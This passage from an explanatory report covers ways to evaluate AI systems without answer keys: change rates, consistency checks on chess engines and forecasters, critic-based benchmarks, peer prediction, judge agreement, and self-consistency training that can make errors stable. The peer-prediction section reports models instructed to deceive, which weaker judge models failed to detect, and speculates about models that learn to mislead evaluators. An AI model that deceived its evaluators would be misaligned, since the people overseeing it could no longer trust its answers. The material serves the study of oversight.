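| Expenditure horizon | The highest spending at which the agent matches or beats a person who spends the same | Nothing about human equivalence |

Returns to spending are the closest to what a change rate seems to measure. If the score rises by equal amounts each time spending is multiplied by ten, a natural measure is

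return = (score at larger budget − score at smaller budget) ÷ log₁₀(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)

An agent whose score rises from 40% at 1 million tokens to 55% at 10 million has a return of 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If 25% of its answers changed between the two budgets, an evaluator without scores would know only that the return was between −25 and +25 points. Other agents' scores follow a power law, in which each 1% increase in spending raises the score by a roughly constant percentage. METR measures these agents' returns by that percentage, which an evaluator also can't calculate from the share of answers that changed.

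Match results can also measure returns, but they too require a way to score solutions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents' solutions at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and converts the results to Elo ratings. Taking ten times as many independent samples and keeping the best adds 400 points, because when a scorer picks the best solution from two pools, one ten times the size of the other, it comes from the larger pool 10 times out of 11. This gain reflects only how often the larger pool wins, so its solutions could be much better or only slightly better. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but at large budgets they no longer improved faster than repeated sampling would have.

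METR also distinguishes between following one run as it uses more compute and starting separate runs with different budgets. The two give comparable results only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it is given. An agent told it has a larger budget might start a task differently, as a person might with a week instead of a day. Its answer after 1 million tokens of a 10-million-token run could then differ from its answer in a run limited to 1 million, which would affect both its score and the count of changed answers.

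An evaluator could in principle identify a plateau from answer changes alone, but very few answers could change. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat when it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. Over one doubling, that allows a rise of only 0.3 points, so an evaluator without scores would need a change rate below 0.3% to be sure the curve was nearly flat. In Yorke's tests, rerun noise alone was well above that rate.

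## Judging systems that people cannot check

In 1970, strong players could have graded the moves of any chess program. Manheim points out that such grades would have ranked programs well until the late 1990s, when grandmasters' moves were no longer always the ones that won games. Ten years later, the leading engines were all better than the people who would have graded them. Chess programmers could still measure progress by having engines play each other.

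In most fields, systems cannot be compared by playing them against each other in a match. Manheim gives the example of a system that detects cancer on scans where no doctor can see it. If doctors' judgements serve as the answer key, each of these correct diagnoses counts as a false alarm, and the system's score falls as it improves. Somebody could discover the mistake by checking which patients developed visible cancer a year later. If a system recommends an unusual treatment, there may be no such record, because doctors who reject the advice never find out whether it would have worked.

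An evaluator can count changed answers without an answer key, so a change-rate test looks like a possible substitute.

### How a change-rate test would run

1. Choose the questions and budgets in advance, for example 1,000 questions at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, and keep every question at every budget.
2. Run the system at least twice at each budget to measure rerun noise.
3. Count the answers that change from each budget to the next, and subtract the noise.
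4. On the questions that people can check, find out how many changes were helpful and how many unchanged answers were right.
5. Assume that the same proportions hold on the other questions, and use them to estimate accuracy there.

Fixing the questions and budgets in advance stops the evaluator from picking whichever steps give the smoothest curve. Keeping every question avoids the selection that distorted Rebel's counts. The evaluator also needs a rule for runs that reach the limit without an answer, since otherwise many runs will be counted as changes only because a larger budget let them finish.

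The second step at least doubles the compute required and may still leave the result unclear. Suppose 10% of answers change between two budgets and 8% change between reruns at each budget. On 1,000 questions, the 2-point excess has a margin of error of about 2.2 points if the counts vary independently.

The first three steps don't show whether the changes were improvements. The fourth step does, but only for questions to which the evaluator has the correct answers and could calculate accuracy directly. The change count is useful only for the remaining questions, so the whole test depends on the fifth step.

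In this made-up example, people can check 600 of the 1,000 questions. The last two columns show two possibilities for the other 400.

| | Checkable | Uncheckable, same proportions | Uncheckable, different proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong to right | 8% | 8% | 3% |
| Right to wrong | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong to other wrong | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Unchanged answers that are right | 95% | 95% | 30% |
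| Right at larger budget | 93.5% | 93.5% | 30% |

The evaluator sees a 10% change rate in every column and would estimate 93.5% accuracy on the uncheckable questions, even if the true accuracy were 30%.

Results on labelled benchmarks give little reason to expect the proportions to hold on other problems. When Liu and Wang stopped a model once it had repeated an answer, it lost little accuracy on grade-school mathematics but most of its accuracy on AIME problems. Someone who used the grade-school results to decide how far to trust a repeated answer would have trusted it far too much on AIME.

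An evaluator can partly test the fifth step by treating the hardest checkable questions as if they were uncheckable. For example, they could sort questions by how long experts need to solve them, work out the proportions on the easiest three-quarters, and predict the system's accuracy on the rest. If the prediction failed, they would have no basis for extrapolating to questions that people cannot check. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, because uncheckable questions may differ in more than difficulty. Checkable questions usually have a short answer, a proof or a program that tests the answer, and a system may behave differently on questions with none of these.

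### Consistency checks

Two answers can contradict each other even when nobody knows which is wrong. A football team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to survive its group stage, so if a system gives winning the higher probability, at least one of its two estimates is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built tests from such rules, using questions whose right answers must be related in a known way.

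They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Leela searched 400 nodes per position, which they considered enough for superhuman play. They then changed the positions in ways that should have had little or no effect on the rating. The table gives the share of positions in which the ratings before and after the change differed by more than each amount.

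| Change | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring the position, so that White and Black swap places | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two ratings of equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more, because no true value can be closer than 0.25 to both. A count of changed moves gives no such minimum error. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move was played, Leela gave Black no chance, because the move had allowed White to threaten mate.

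More search made the ratings more consistent. These figures are for recommended moves:

| Search nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

From 400 to 3,200 nodes, each doubling removed about 31% of the differences above 0.05 and almost half of those above 0.25. Deeper search also helped Stockfish. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a replication in which Martin and colleagues found that each position had a depth beyond which its symmetric versions no longer received different scores.

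However, consistency is a poor guide to which engine is stronger. Fluri and colleagues ran Stockfish with a neural evaluation function and with a hand-written one, and gave each enough search to score about 50% against Leela, which made them about equally strong. Mirroring a position changed the neural version's rating by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions, more than three times the hand-written version's 1.4%.

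Random testing can also miss rare failures. With 1,600 nodes, rotating or reflecting a randomly generated board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of cases. When the researchers used a genetic algorithm to find boards with such changes, the figure rose to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

Outside games, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts from GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. For 10.9% of events, the probabilities it gave for the event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a more complex check based on Bayes' rule, it had large violations in 58.8% of cases. The researchers also asked the same question four times to measure noise, and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large violations.

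Forecasts are useful for validating consistency checks because the true outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Some checks involving conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy across forecasters. An evaluator could use these checks to rank forecasters provisionally, but they don't show how accurate a particular forecaster is. A forecaster that answered 50% to every yes/no question would pass the negation, paraphrasing and Bayes' rule checks perfectly without any information about the events.

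### Critics that look for specific errors

Confirming that a 50-page proof is right may be beyond any available judge, but checking whether one particular step follows from the last is often feasible. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, use this difference in a method they call critique-resilient benchmarking. An answer counts as correct if no critic can point to an error that a judge confirms. The procedure is as follows:

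1. One model writes a question and answers it. If a second model shows that the question is flawed or that this answer is wrong, the evaluators drop the question.
2. The second model gives its own answer.
3. The first model either accepts this answer or claims a specific error, and the two can debate the claim.
4. Other models vote on the claim. If they are not unanimous, people decide.

The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics. Human judging took about 90 hours. The models' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three mathematics competitions. These correlations are encouraging but only limited evidence, because even a crude test would put most of such a wide range of models in the right order. The four strongest models formed a cluster, and someone evaluating frontier models would most need to know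 how those four rank.

The judges could be much weaker than the models they judged. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with single models, including GPT-3.5, the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.98 or higher. Checking one claimed error seems much easier than solving the problem.

Critics can find stable errors, such as a faulty step that a model repeats at every compute budget. But an answer that survives their criticism may still contain an error they missed, and a stronger critic could later overturn the answer. The method also works only when someone can demonstrate an error from a short excerpt, so it suits mathematics and programming better than policy advice or creative writing.

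### Peer prediction

A better-informed person can often predict a less-informed person's mistake, but not the other way round. In their slides on the method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this with a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people would say that it turns three times, because the larger circle's circumference is three times as long. It actually turns four times, because following the curve adds one more turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, but someone who says three has no reason to expect others to say four. The 1982 SAT, a US college admission test, included the same problem, and the test's official answer was wrong.

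Qiu and colleagues apply this idea to language models. A model called the expert estimates the probability of Bob's answer, reads Alice's answer, and estimates the probability again. Alice's score is

log(probability after reading Alice's answer) − log(probability before)

If Alice's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, she scores about 1.39, using natural logarithms. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, she scores about −0.69. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of models and averages the scores.

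Under some assumptions, no model can expect to gain by giving a dishonest answer if the others are honest. The simplest proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption but requires many varied models. Neither covers models that collude. Honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every model sincerely answers "three" to the circle problem, their answers will predict each other well, and the scores won't show that the correct answer is four.

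In the experiments, larger Llama models received higher average scores on questions from 85 subjects. The researchers also told some models to answer deceptively. Models that judged these answers directly were worse than chance at identifying deception when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert. The deceptive models had been told to deceive, so it is less clear how well the method would work on a model that had learned to mislead evaluators. The scores only rank models and don't measure how often the best one is right.

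### Agreement between judges

Another possibility is to ask several strong models to score an output and trust the result if they agree. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tested this in March 2026. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored answers by 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, but agreed less about individual answers:

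| Type of model being judged | Average correlation between judges |
|---|---|
| Base models, without further training | 0.81 |
| Models trained to follow instructions | 0.77 |
| Reasoning models | 0.76 |

Across all 32 models, the judges tended to agree less about models with higher quality scores (a rank correlation of −0.51). Song and colleagues suggest that judges rely on surface features such as fluency and formatting, which are enough to recognize a bad answer but not to compare good ones. Part of the decline may be statistical, because strong models' answers probably vary less in quality and correlations tend to fall when there is less variation. DeepSeek-R1 fit the pattern, with the highest average score and one of the lowest levels of agreement (0.62), but agreement was even lower (0.60) for the model with the lowest average score. The quality scores came from the same three judges,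 so the study has no independent measure of which answers were best.

Judges can also agree on a mistaken score. In one task, a model wrote a business plan for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, although the government had banned such businesses in 2021. When both were prompted to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

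The label-free tests can reveal different kinds of error:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate | Answers that depend on the budget | Stable errors, and whether a change helped |
| Consistency checks | Answers that cannot all be right | Errors that fit together |
| Critics | Specific errors that a judge can confirm | Errors that no critic finds |
| Peer prediction | Models whose answers are less informative | Misconceptions that the models share |
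| Agreement between judges | Outputs that judges assess differently | Flaws that all the judges overlook |

An evaluator can combine these tests, but they could all miss a mistake that every available model makes and that breaks no rule anyone has thought to check.

### When stability becomes a training target

Developers can use agreement among a model's answers to train it as well as to evaluate it. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each question eight times. A frozen copy of the original model merges the attempts into one reference answer. On mathematics problems, the model earns a reward for attempts that match the reference. On medical questions, the frozen copy turns the reference into a checklist, and GPT-4o marks each attempt against it.

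*Compute as Teacher* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. It trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which improved by up to 30% on HealthBench and 33% on MATH-500, relative to their starting scores. A trained model's single answer was about as good as the original model's merged answer, or better.

Before training, merging already beat voting for one model, Qwen 3 4B. On MATH-500, its merged answer differed from the majority vote on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86.3% of those cases. The gain is therefore between 3.5 and 4.1 points, which fits the reported accuracies of 81% for voting and 85% for merging. Without labels, the 4.8% disagreement rate could also have reflected a loss of the same size.

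The improvement from training eventually levelled off as the eight attempts became more alike and merging them added less. Jayalath and colleagues describe this as a known limitation of reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers become less varied as it improves.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes Internal Coherence Maximization, a 2025 method that finds a consistent set of labels and trains a model on them. The model must be able to predict each label from the others, and no two labels can contradict each other. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be labelled "true" if they give different answers. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. In a test of whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method reached 80% accuracy.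 People's labels were perfectly consistent but only an estimated 60% accurate.

Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses during training. It was right on 75.0% of a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. But the method can find only concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. On a helpfulness task, when they removed the ban on contradictions, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

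Majority voting is a simpler source of training labels, and it shows most clearly how training can stop a model's answers from changing without correcting its errors. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions, and each gives its more common answer to each question 60% of the time. That answer is right on 70% of questions for Model A and 30% for Model B. A developer then rewards each model for agreeing with its own majority answer until it always does.

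| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer right | 54% | 70% | 46% | 30% |
| Change rate from a single answer to a large vote | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Stable errors | 18% | 30% | 42% | 70% |

The change rate falls from 40% to zero for both models, although one gains 16 points and the other loses 16. Stable errors increase even in the model that improves, because training makes occasional mistakes permanent wherever the model's more common answer is wrong.

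*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of a model's most common answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training collapsed sooner with 16 or more samples. In the collapses that *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes, the model's reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem.

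Still, training on majority votes often works. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five small models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 50.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500 but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on another set of mathematics questions.

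*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers an explanation for the successes. If the wrong votes on different questions have nothing in common, they push the model in different directions and mostly cancel out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels barely affected the direction of training, but reversing the same share according to one rule ruined it. Models trained on correct labels were still more accurate. Most of the remaining mistakes in vote-based rewards may be stable errors. When *TRUER* (2026) checked one small model's rewards against the right answers, 82% of the mistakes late in training were rewards for wrong answers.

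Training or prompting for logical consistency has also had mixed results. The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) improved the Brier score, averaged over three runs, from 0.152 to 0.138 (lower is better). But when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for the negation rule and rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases.

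A model rewarded for repeating its answers to particular questions would tend to change its answers less often on those questions than on new ones. An evaluator who has worked out what a change rate means for one model would therefore need to work it out again after this kind of training, using labelled questions that the developer had kept out of the training.
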